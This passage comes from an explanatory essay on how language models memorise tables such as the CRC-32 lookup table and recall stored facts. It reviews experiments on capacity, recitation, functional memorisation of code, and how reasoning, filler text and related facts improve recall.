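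Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers memorising random labels. Capacity evidently depends on what the model has to store and how it is trained.

The CRC-32 table contains 256 × 32 = 8,192 bits. Storing them in full would take the following share of a model:

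| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Parameters for the CRC-32 table |
|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 10,400 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 4,100 |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 2,300 |

Even on the lowest estimate, the table would take up fewer than one in ten million of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. This extrapolates a long way, because Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters, which they filled only with random data. But even if the estimate were far off, the table would still take up a tiny share of GPT-3's parameters.

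A model is more likely to fail to memorise a table because the table is rare in its training data than because the model lacks capacity. Even a large model with ample capacity may not learn a rare table, as with the rarest of the invented biographies that Gu and colleagues used.

### The CRC-32 table and the rule behind it

CRC-32 turns a file of any length into a 32-bit number, its checksum. A sender transmits the checksum along with the file, and the receiver recomputes it. If the two numbers differ, something changed in transit. PNG images and Ethernet networks both use CRC-32.

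The calculation needs only two operations. A right shift moves every bit one place to the right and drops the last bit. XOR, short for "exclusive or", compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. In hexadecimal, F XOR 6 is 9, because 1111 and 0110 differ in the first and last bits, so the result is 1001.

The table has one entry for each possible byte, numbered 00 to FF. To compute an entry, a program starts from the entry's own number and repeats the same step eight times. It shifts the number right, and if the dropped bit was a 1, it XORs the result with the constant EDB88320. For entry 01, the steps are:

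| Step | Dropped bit | Result | The result is also entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | EDB88320 | 80 |
| 2 | 0 | 76DC4190 | 40 |
| 3 | 0 | 3B6E20C8 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 1DB71064 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0EDB8832 | 08 |
| 6 | 0 | 076DC419 | 04 |
| 7 | 1 | EE0E612C | 02 |
| 8 | 0 | 77073096 | 01 |

In step 1, the shift turns 00000001 into zero, and XOR with the constant gives the constant. The next five steps are plain shifts, because each number ends in a 0 bit. In step 7, the number is 076DC419, which ends in a 1 bit, so the shift gives 03B6E20C and XOR with the constant then gives EE0E612C. One more shift gives 77073096, which is entry 01.

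Every intermediate result in the last column is itself a table entry, and XOR of these eight values gives all the other entries. Entry 03, for example, is entry 01 XOR entry 02, or 990951BA. These eight numbers are therefore enough to rebuild all 256 entries, and so is the single constant together with the rule. A model needs the 8,192 bits in the capacity estimate only if it stores the table as an arbitrary list.

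With the table, a program can process a whole character at once. The letter "a" is 61 in hexadecimal, and its checksum takes one lookup:

1. Start with FFFFFFFF.
2. XOR the last byte, FF, with 61. The result, 9E, is the number of the entry to look up.
3. Read entry 9E, which is 17B7BE43.
4. Shift the starting value right by eight bits, which gives 00FFFFFF, and XOR it with the entry. The result is 174841BC.
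5. Flip every bit. The checksum is E8B7BE43.

A longer text needs one lookup per character, and each lookup depends on the previous result. Bender's *hash crc 32* gives a C function that produces identical results without the table by carrying out the eight shift-and-XOR steps for every character.

A model that works through such a calculation can likewise recall entry 9E (17B7BE43) directly, compute it in eight steps from the index 9E, or combine five remembered entries (80, 10, 08, 04 and 02) with XOR. All three methods give the same value, so a reader cannot tell from a correct entry which one the model used.

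One wrong digit makes the entry wrong, however the model produces it. If a model writes each digit with 99.9% accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets all 2,048 digits right only about 13% of the time.

### Programs that contain the table

Carlini (2024), in *My benchmark for large language models*, describes a public collection of nearly 100 tests taken from real conversations with language models. One test asks for a C program that calculates the CRC-32 checksum of "correct horse battery staple" without calling a built-in CRC-32 function. The test runs the program and looks for CB7E6E10 in the output. The prompt does not ask for a table, and many answers build one from EDB88320 or apply the rule directly. Some answers, however, write out the constants from memory. Here are five of them, from two sets of published transcripts:

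| Constants written out | Comparison with the standard table | Program's output | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table in hexadecimal | All 256 entries correct | Correct | Pass |
| Full table in decimal | Correct in the entries that the program used | Correct, but in decimal | Fail |
| 173 entries, then cut off | All 173 correct | None | Fail |
| 173 entries, then cut off | All 173 correct | None | Fail |
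| 169 entries, then cut off | All 169 correct | None | Fail |

Four of the five programs fail, but none because of a wrong constant. The decimal program printed 3414060560, which is CB7E6E10 in base 10. The last three answers stop in the middle of a number, apparently because they reached a length limit, so they do not compile.

The four hexadecimal tables together contain 771 complete entries, or 6,168 digits, with no errors. At 99.9% accuracy per digit, an error-free run of that length would happen about 0.2% of the time, so these models were probably more accurate than that. But the three unfinished answers largely repeat one another, so the evidence is weaker than 6,168 independent digits would be.

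A model can pass the test even if its table contains errors. The phrase has 28 characters, so the program looks up at most 28 of the 256 entries. If the lookups are spread evenly, a table with one wrong entry would still give the right checksum about nine times in ten. Confirming that a model has recited the whole table correctly requires comparing it with the standard table.

The transcripts do contain one kind of mistake, which is skipped entries. The test extracts each program from the answer before running it. For the three unfinished answers, a model must have done this by writing the program out again, because the extracted versions continue past the point where the answers stop. Two of these versions skip the same four entries, 84 to 87, then continue with the right digits. In a finished table, every later constant would be four places too early, and most lookups in the second half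 would fail. A per-digit error rate does not capture this effect. If a source file prints four constants per line, entries 84 to 87 make up exactly one line, so the model may have skipped a line of remembered code. A model that calculated each entry from its number would be unlikely to make that mistake.

Several answers that used the rule also stated which checksum the program would print. Three of them gave F4947635, 67D11A42 and C6A1221D, but the programs printed CB7E6E10. These models could recall the constant and write a correct procedure, but they guessed the result of 28 dependent steps without carrying them out.

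This evidence all comes from individual transcripts. Carlini designed the test to check whether models write working programs, and nobody varied the prompt or the table's length to measure memory. The answers contain code rather than a chain of thought, so they are evidence that models can recite a table, but not that they can work from one they have recited.

### Familiar hashes and invented ones

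Hashes can help distinguish memory from calculation. The MD5 hash of "hello", 5d41402abc4b2a76b9719d911017c592, appears often in programming tutorials. Calculating it takes 64 rounds of arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, and a small change to the input alters the whole result, so a model that gives the right answer at once has almost certainly memorised it.

Sun, Liu and colleagues built this contrast into a benchmark in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026). The easy hash questions ask for the MD5 or SHA-1 hash of a well-known short string. The medium ones use phrases such as "machine learning", whose hashes are less common in training text. The hard ones use five algorithms altered to have non-standard constants, so no model can have seen the answers. A companion task on codes ranges in difficulty from Morse code for "SOS" to substitution ciphers with arbitrary alphabets.

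Six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters answered the questions without tools. On average they got 69.4% of the easy questions right, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. These averages cover 18 kinds of task, including arithmetic, dates and schedules, and Sun and colleagues do not report the hash questions separately. The results therefore confirm that the levels differ in difficulty overall, but they do not measure how many hashes the models had memorised. The published example of a hard hash question names the altered algorithm but does not define it, so a wrong answer shows that memory did not help, but not whether the model could have followed the algorithm if it had been defined.

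Before a model starts to answer a question, its internal vectors already contain a good deal of information about whether it can answer. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these vectors at the last token of the question. It predicted whether the model would fail without a tool, with scores of 0.89 to 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of this may reflect how hard a question looks, for example because it contains very large numbers.

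### Writing a table and then using it

A perfectly recited table is of little use if the model can't read values off it. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested reciting a table and reading from it together, using the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "a" becomes "d", and the whole cipher fits in a lookup table with 26 entries.

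They took 25 short English texts and 25 made of nonsense words and had models encode and decode them. One prompt asked for the answer alone. Another asked for a lookup table followed by the answer, and a third left the format open. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they tested in December 2024, was the only model to do well on any of it. On English text, its answers were completely right this often:

| What the prompt asked for | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
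|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64% | 11% | 4% |
| Lookup table, then answer | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| Any format | 82% | 40% | 34% |

GPT-4o almost always wrote its lookup tables in the right format, and every table in that format was correct. But at shifts of 6 and 9, its answers were no better than without a table. On nonsense words, it got at most 6% of answers right at any of the three shifts when given the prompt with the table. GPT-4o could also write a program for the cipher that always worked when Musawi and Lu ran it, but the answer it gave alongside the program was often wrong.

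Musawi and Lu suggest that the model had memorised the tables and programs instead of reasoning them out. They may be right, but the alphabet is simple enough for a model to generate a shifted version on the spot. Either way, the model failed when it applied the table. The results with an open format support this. When decoding, GPT-4o wrote out the substitution for each letter of the message and got 100%, 80% and 68% of the English texts right at the three shifts. When encoding, it gave only the final text and got 64%, 0% and 0%.

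Even on nonsense words, decoding reached 28–40% and encoding at most 4%, so guessing English words from a few letters could explain only part of the gap between them. Listing the whole table at the start was evidently not enough for GPT-4o, but writing down each lookup helped. The better results at a shift of 3 also suggest that models rely on memory, because that shift is the most common in web text.

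This was a small experiment on models that are now two years old. Musawi and Lu also tried DeepSeek-R1 on a single nonsense text in February 2025, which is only anecdotal evidence. R1 failed to produce the correct encoding, "udnler coptzh", in all five attempts, sometimes after writing out correct steps. It swapped two neighbouring letters four times and got a single letter wrong once. Current models can edit compiled programs bit by bit and would presumably find both tasks easy, but the result is still a reason not to treat a correct table as proof that a model can use it.

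### Code remembered by what it does

Most of the evidence so far concerns exact text, but a model can also remember what a piece of code does and write it in a different form. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in four open models and five programming languages. They selected functions with nontrivial logic, such as hard-coded business rules, from the training data and gave the models the first line of each function and some of the code before it.

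A function counted as functionally memorised if the model's version met three conditions:

- It behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs that an AI coding agent had devised for it, usually ten.
- Its text differed from the original by a standard measure of overlapping phrases.
- A reference model, usually an earlier copy from before training on that data, did not produce equivalent behaviour.

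Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three criteria. The models had memorised 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions almost word for word. Functional memorisation was 20–70% more common in the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3 than in the 7-billion-parameter version. It was also more common for functions with many similar variants in the training text.

The reference model is the main strength of this experiment, because it screens out code that any competent model would write. However, the comparison is only approximate, because the reference model is an earlier copy that missed a whole stage of training and not just one function. Some of the difference may therefore come from a general improvement at programming.

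CRC-32 code varies in the way Meeus and colleagues describe. Programmers can rename the variables, reorder the steps, print the constants in decimal or generate them from the rule without changing the checksum. The answers in Carlini's transcripts vary in all these ways, which suggests that the models had learned the algorithm in several forms, including the literal table.

### Tables recited in the course of reasoning

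Direct evidence is scarcest for reasoning models combining these skills by reciting a hexadecimal table in their chain of thought and calculating from it. No controlled experiment appears to have measured how accurately models recite the AES S-box, MD5's constants or the CRC-32 table while they reason. In the uuencode transcript, the model did something similar when it recalled an ASCII code and then subtracted from it, but this is only one transcript and ASCII is a much easier table.

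Comparing CRC-32 table entries with MD5 constants could help show whether a model is recalling or calculating. A CRC-32 entry takes eight simple steps to compute, so a reasoning model might rebuild it without having memorised it. MD5's constant number *i* is the whole-number part of 2³² × |sin *i*|, with *i* in radians. The first is D76AA478. A model computing it by hand would need the sine of 1 to about ten decimal places, which takes much longer and leaves more room for error. If a model gave both kinds of constant quickly and correctly, recall would be the better explanation. A model that managed only the CRC-32 entries and wrote out the shifts would probably be calculating.

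A model that has memorised a table as running text may recite it perfectly from the start but fail when asked for entry 9E alone, because it has learned which constant follows which rather than each constant's entry number. Asking for single entries in random order would test this. Supplying an altered table in the prompt would show whether the model uses the values it is given or the ones it remembers.

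## Why reasoning helps a model recall what it has stored

Reasoning often improves a model's answers to simple factual questions by a lot, even though these questions have no intermediate results to work out. Working step by step helps a model add numbers or decode a string because the text it writes holds such results. To say in which year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame, however, a model needs only a single date, which it has either stored or not. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested reasoning models on TriviaQA, both normally and with the reasoning forced to be empty. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, got 60.1% right with reasoning and 45.2% without. Olmo-3-7B-Think, another open model, got 55.1% with reasoning and 41.4% without. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained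 only about one percentage point.

The additional correct answers could be lucky guesses, conclusions drawn from other facts, or facts that the model had stored but could not otherwise produce. To choose between these explanations, researchers need to know what the model has stored.

### Stored but out of reach

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that distinguishes facts a model never stored ("empty shelves") from facts it stored but can't produce when asked ("lost keys"). Both count as wrong answers on an ordinary quiz.

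The test covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To check whether the model had encoded a fact, Calderon and colleagues gave it the text leading up to the answer, typically about 100 words, and had it continue the text or answer a question about it. To check recall, they asked four questions without that text. Two followed the order of the article, in different wordings (where did Oasis first play?), and two reversed it (which band first played at the Boardwalk?).

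Each model answered every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers. Let *g*(*q*) be the share of correct answers to question *q*, leaving out the few that the grader could not call right or wrong. The definitions are then:

- A model encodes a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions, answered without reasoning.
- It knows a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for all four of the other questions.
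- It recalls a fact if it both encodes and knows it.

Every fact then falls into one of five groups for each model:

| Group | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

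Calderon and colleagues collected about 4.5 million answers from 13 models, tested with and without reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of the facts without reasoning and 11–12% with it. Smaller models more often lacked the fact. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts the model had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures became a larger share of the remaining errors.

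In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly. *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary for Google Research by Calderon and Yona (2026), gives a recovery rate of 5–15% for facts that the model had not encoded, although one passage of the original paper puts the upper end at 20%. This large difference is the best evidence that reasoning mostly retrieves stored facts, because lucky guessing should help about equally in both cases. It is harder to rule out that the model works out the answer from other facts, because a model that lacks one fact probably also lacks the related facts it would need. But the questions were chosen to need only one fact, so there was usually little to work out.

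The encoding test is easier to pass than the recall test. A model passes the encoding test if it succeeds on either of two questions, with helpful text in front of it, but it must succeed on all four questions to count as knowing the fact. If it had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the four, it would be counted as not knowing 34% of the facts. The chances are surely not independent, but the size of the gap between encoding and recall depends on these choices. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in their training data, so 95–98% is probably too high for more obscure material.

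### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall fails most often where a question differs from what the model saw in training, or where it saw the fact only a few times. For Gemini 3 Pro, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. The model had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a small difference. Among the encoded facts, the difference in recall was much larger, and reasoning reduced it. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern with reversed questions:

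| Encoded facts | Recalled without reasoning | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, popular facts | 84.6% | 11.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, rare facts | 63.3% | 20.1 points |
| GPT-5, questions in the article's order | 82.9% | 12 points |
| GPT-5, reversed questions | 74% | 19 points |

A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't name A when asked about B. This difficulty with reversed questions is known as the reversal curse, and many researchers concluded from it that the model had learned the link in only one direction. Calderon and colleagues also asked the questions as multiple choice, with the right answer beside three plausible wrong ones. In that format, reversed questions were no harder than the others for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions and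 fail only at recall.

When "Oasis" is one of the options in a multiple-choice question about which band first played at a particular club, a model can start from the band and recall where it first played, which is the direction it learned. Choosing the right option therefore shows that the model has stored the fact, but not that it can recall the band from the club alone. This suggests that reasoning can help by letting the model list some Manchester bands and check each one in the direction it learned.

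Models also find recognition easier than recall when the facts don't involve reversal. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to eight open models and tested them after every pass through the training text. The models learned to tell true statements from false ones before they could produce the answers. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 showed the same gap on basketball scores from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time, but accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones.

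### The same facts, with and without a way to retrieve them

Nobody outside the company that trains a commercial model knows which facts appeared in its training data or how often. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, avoided this problem by training small models on the capitals of invented countries. One copy of a model with 410 million parameters was trained on 1,000 such facts, each written only as a statement of the form "The capital of A is B". Another copy was trained on the same facts in that form and four others, including questions and lines of dialogue. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals from identical statements.

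Both copies could complete the new statements more than 99% of the time. But when the prompt was a list item, "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the first copy got 0% right and the second got 97.7%. Four times as much training on the new facts did not help the first copy. The second copy had evidently learned how to retrieve capitals before it learned the capitals themselves. The practice facts helped even when they were about currencies, though they helped less when every practice answer was wrong.

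In the copy that failed, Jang and colleagues then replaced a single internal vector at the last position before the answer. They replaced the vector that the list item had produced with the one that the familiar statement produced, and accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The capitals were already stored in the parameters, and the state of the network just before the answer determined whether the model produced them.

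Anything a model writes before answering also changes that state, so reasoning could plausibly affect recall this way. But Jang and colleagues did not test reasoning, and their models were tiny by current standards. Large models also seem much less sensitive to wording. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in 104 statistical comparisons between two ways of phrasing the same question, perhaps because large models have seen questions in so many forms.

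### Answers that repeated sampling cannot find

If a model gives the wrong answer once, it might give the right one on another try. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly on each try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*,

and the score for a set of questions is the average over them.

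| Chance of a right answer on each try | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

A method that only makes fairly likely answers more likely will raise pass@1 but do little for pass@100, because a hundred tries would have found those answers anyway. A higher pass@100 means that the method produces correct answers that were very unlikely before.

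In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used this measure on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Users can switch reasoning on or off in all three, so the study compares two modes of the same model, with the same stored knowledge. They sampled 100 answers per question on two sets of 1,000 questions. SimpleQA-Verified contains hard questions on many subjects, like the one about Pennington. EntityQuestions uses fixed templates, such as who wrote a given book or who is married to a given person.

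Reasoning improved pass@k for every model on both sets. The improvement often grew with *k*, and in some cases pass@k nearly doubled, as for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. Reasoning did not help more on questions that the dataset's makers labelled as needing reasoning or several steps than on simple ones, though there were too few of the labelled questions to compare precisely.

Part of a gain in pass@100 could come from more varied guessing. A model that knew nothing and guessed evenly among 50 possible years would hit the right one within 100 tries 87% of the time. This is unlikely on EntityQuestions, because Gekhman and colleagues chose templates with very many possible answers. Calderon and colleagues also found that models trained to reason gave correct answers more consistently with reasoning switched on. More varied guessing would not explain why the first answer improved.

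### Extra computation from meaningless text

Gekhman and colleagues then tried to find out which part of the reasoning helped, using only Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first test, they let the model reason about a question, replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. This repeated text, called filler, gives the model more computation but no information.

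| Share of first answers that were correct | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated "Let me think." | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Real reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row leaves out 25 questions from one set and 39 from the other, so small differences between the last two rows mean little. For a single answer, filler apparently gave most of the benefit of reasoning, but over the whole range of pass@k, filler of any length did worse than real reasoning.

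Gekhman and colleagues found that the model did consistently better when its reasoning repeated "Let me think." than when it contained the sentence only once. The two versions differed only in length, so the additional text itself must have helped, and the benefit can't come entirely from Google having trained the model to work better in reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

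Filler can help because the network computes a vector for every token in every layer, whatever the token means, and the model's attention steps can draw on these extra vectors when it writes its answer. This gives the model more room to search in parallel, which may be what difficult recall requires. Filler does not add sequential steps as ordinary reasoning does, because its text is the same whatever the network computes. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that a row of dots did not help LaMDA with word problems, but LaMDA had no training in reasoning.

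The question about Pennington is one of the published examples. The model answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning, although it had only restated the question and planned a web search, which it could not do. It also answered 2018 after repeated filler, but gave a wrong answer after a single "Let me think." A one-year difference could easily be chance, so the averages are better evidence than this case.

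### Related facts as cues

Gekhman and colleagues found that a model's reasoning about a simple question mostly lists possible answers, plans searches and mentions related facts, and rarely contains a derivation. They suspected that the related facts make the answer easier to retrieve, and named the effect factual priming, after a theory in psychology that thinking of one concept makes connected ones easier to recall.

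They tested this in several steps:

1. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted the facts stated in each piece of reasoning.
2. Another pass removed facts that only repeated the question.
3. A further pass removed every statement that gave away the answer, whether the correct one or the one the model had chosen.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the question again with reasoning off and the remaining list in its prompt.
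5. For comparison, it also answered with a list of the same length that contained only a meaningless repeated sentence.

The real facts helped much more than the meaningless list and recovered most of the gain in pass@k from full reasoning. They helped even more when Gekhman and colleagues used them to replace the model's reasoning instead of adding them to the prompt. On EntityQuestions, this matched full reasoning with far less text.

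The lists could still mention the answer, for example as one of several candidates, and this might have been enough of a hint. Gekhman and colleagues therefore ran a version without any fact that mentioned the answer. It did worse than the ordinary list but still considerably better than the meaningless one. So the hint accounted for part of the benefit, but facts that did not contain the answer also helped.

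In one case, Gekhman and colleagues asked the model to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it wrongly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly gave Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. They then removed the tenth king from the list and showed the model the rest, with reasoning off, and it again answered correctly. When given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. In *Thinking to recall*, a shorter account of the work, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) describe the first nine kings as a "semantic warm-up" for the tenth.

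More simply, "the tenth king" is a position in a list, and few texts about Birendra are likely to mention the number. Once nine kings are written down, the model only has to produce the next name, and many histories of Nepal would present the fact in that form. The list turned an unusual question into a familiar continuation, as the passage from Wikipedia did in the encoding test of Calderon and colleagues. The model also counted the kings by listing them, so this example is less purely about recall than the one about Pennington.

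### How false facts spread

A model that supplies its own cues can supply wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in 100 pieces of reasoning per question, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search, and kept those in which every fact could be judged true or false. Final answers were correct this often:

| Facts in the reasoning | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All true | 41.4% | 71.1% |
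| At least one false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

This comparison exaggerates the harm done by false facts. On an obscure subject, a model is more likely both to state false facts and to get the answer wrong, even if the first error does not cause the second. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same question. They kept questions with at least ten pieces of reasoning that contained false facts and at least ten with true ones, and dropped those the model always got right or always got wrong. For each question, they plotted the success rate after false facts against the success rate after true ones. If false facts made no difference, the points would lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

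If the fitted line passes near zero, a question that the model answers correctly 50% of the time after true facts would be answered correctly about 42% of the time after a false one. That effect is much smaller than the drop in the raw figures, particularly on EntityQuestions, where the success rate fell by more than half. Even the slopes may overstate the effect, because ten answers give only a rough estimate of a success rate, and random error in the rate on the horizontal axis pushes a fitted slope below 1. The comparison also doesn't establish that false facts cause wrong answers, since a false fact might only be a sign that the attempt had already gone wrong. Inserting false facts into otherwise good reasoning would be a better test.

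Still, one error can plausibly lead to others, because once a false statement is in the text, every later forward pass takes it as input, just as it would a true one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) gives an example from GPT-OSS-20B. Asked when a researcher had received an honour, the model first suggested "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and ended up fairly sure of that date, which was wrong. With a low reasoning setting, it had declined to answer. On SimpleQA, wrong final answers first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort, so at high effort most of the reasoning came after the model had already named its wrong answer.

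Checking facts could make reasoning more reliable. Gekhman and colleagues calculated that if a model answered only from reasoning that contained facts, all of them true, its accuracy would rise from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This method relies on a checker with web search, which could often look up the answer directly, so the result is more useful as a guide for training than as a way to answer questions.

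The experiments on filler, related facts and false facts all used one model from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the answers and verified the facts. People checked only 20 of its verdicts on individual facts, and all 20 were right. Calderon and colleagues tested their grader more thoroughly and found that graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed 98.2% of the time.

### When more reasoning stops helping

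Switching reasoning on helps a model recall facts, but longer reasoning often doesn't improve recall further. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models without search on three sets of factual questions, increasing the amount of reasoning each time. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much at its highest setting, but its accuracy hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 improved at first, mainly because its lowest reasoning limit had cut the reasoning off before it was finished.

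False answers often became more common with longer reasoning. For GPT-OSS-20B on SimpleQA, their share rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new false answers were to questions the model had declined when it reasoned less. Grok-3 mini gave fewer false answers, mostly because it declined more often. In both cases, longer reasoning changed the model's tendency to answer more than its ability to recall.

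Zhao and colleagues explain the limit with information theory. Let *A* be the correct answer to a question *c*, *M* the trained model, and *R* the answer it finally gives after any amount of reasoning. Then

*I*(*A*; *R* | *c*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M* | *c*),

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The inequality holds because a model without outside sources can use only its parameters and the question. If training left nothing in the parameters about someone's birthday, no amount of reasoning will find it. If the information is there but hard to extract, more computation can help. This fits the difference that Calderon and colleagues found between facts that a model had encoded and facts that it had not.

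The inequality does not determine how much reasoning is enough. Filler stopped helping after about 2,000 tokens, and the results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that real reasoning also recovers most of the reachable facts fairly early.

### Training models to recall

Developers usually train models to reason on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, so the models may not have learned to reason well when recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt tested this by adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt. On factual questions, this raised the scores of four reasoning models by 0.8 points on average. On mathematics, it slightly lowered the scores of the three open models, and only GPT-5.2 improved. The gain on factual questions is small, but it suggests that the models were not already reasoning about facts as well as they could.

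Reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, which rewarded correct answers regardless of the reasoning, raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on new TriviaQA questions from 60.1% to 70.0%. The model also improved on question sets it had not trained on, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA, where answers require combining facts. On SimpleQA, the change from 3.5% to 4.1% was too small to rule out chance. Training the model on its own successful reasoning, without reinforcement learning, raised its TriviaQA score only to 63.8%.

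The reasoning did not look better after training. It grew from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and in many cases the trained model simply named the correct answer earlier. Ma and Hewitt point out that the text most useful for retrieving a memory need not make sense as an argument. The training may instead have improved direct recall, with the reasoning contributing little.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this second possibility in *Beyond Reasoning*. They used reinforcement learning to train models that had to answer without a chain of thought, and removed test questions about facts that also appeared in training. Scores on three sets of factual questions still rose by an average of about 27% relative to their starting values. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters went from 30.2% to 46.4%. Prompting the original models to use a chain of thought helped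 less, and not consistently.

Measured by pass@k, a model did as well with one or two answers after training as it had with 16 or 32 before. With 256 answers, the untrained model did nearly as well as the trained one. Training had therefore mostly raised the probability of correct answers that the model already gave occasionally. SimpleQA scores did not improve here either, presumably because the models almost never produced a correct answer that training could reward.

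Training can teach a model to directly recall a fact that it has trouble retrieving, while reasoning can help it recall the fact each time it answers. It is unknown how much this training would reduce the need for reasoning in the largest models, since Yang and colleagues tested models with at most 72 billion parameters.

### Finding one entry in a memorised table

These experiments used facts about people, places and events, so applying their results to a table of constants, such as the one for CRC-32, is an inference. In the closest test, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (*Beyond Memorization*, 2024) had a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 memorise numbered or titled passages. Given a passage's label, the model could usually recite the passage from the beginning. This worked for 95% of passages made of random characters, which, like hexadecimal constants, have no meaning to help memory.

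Zhu and colleagues then asked the model for single sentences, identified by position, from ordinary passages. It got 34.5% exactly right, mostly first sentences. When it recited the whole passage before answering, it got 98.5%. It had stored the later sentences but could not recall them directly. Shuffling the order of sentences during training also solved the problem, so the difficulty came from the model always having seen the text in one order.

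Models are also trained on the CRC-32 table in one order, so a request for entry 9E alone lacks the entries that usually come before it. If a model recited the table from the start, each entry would help it retrieve the next, as the ninth king did for the tenth, and it would reach 9E with the usual preceding entries in context. If this is right, a reasoning model should recall single entries more reliably than one that has to answer at once, at least if it uses its reasoning to recite the table.

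A model that recites a table to reach one entry can lose its place along the way. Entry 9E is the 159th in the table, so the model must first recite 158 others. If it had a 99.9% chance of keeping its place at each of them, it would reach the right entry about 85% of the time. Numbering the entries would help the model notice a skipped line, but would also make the text look less like the files it had memorised.

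Extra computation might also help by making a weakly stored entry easier to retrieve directly. It could not supply digits the model hasn't stored if the list of numbers is arbitrary. A model could also calculate a CRC-32 entry from the rule. That takes eight steps, each depending on the one before, so writing them down should help far more than writing filler text.

Whether reciting neighbouring entries helps probably depends on how the data appeared in training. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models for closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from particular dates, which are in effect entries in large tables. More reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to how many the models got right. The study compared levels of effort, so some benefit from reasoning may already have been present at the lowest level. Another possible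 explanation is that lottery results reach the web mostly as scattered reports, each seen a few times, so a model may never have memorised them as a sequence it could recite.

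## Combining recalled facts without writing out the steps

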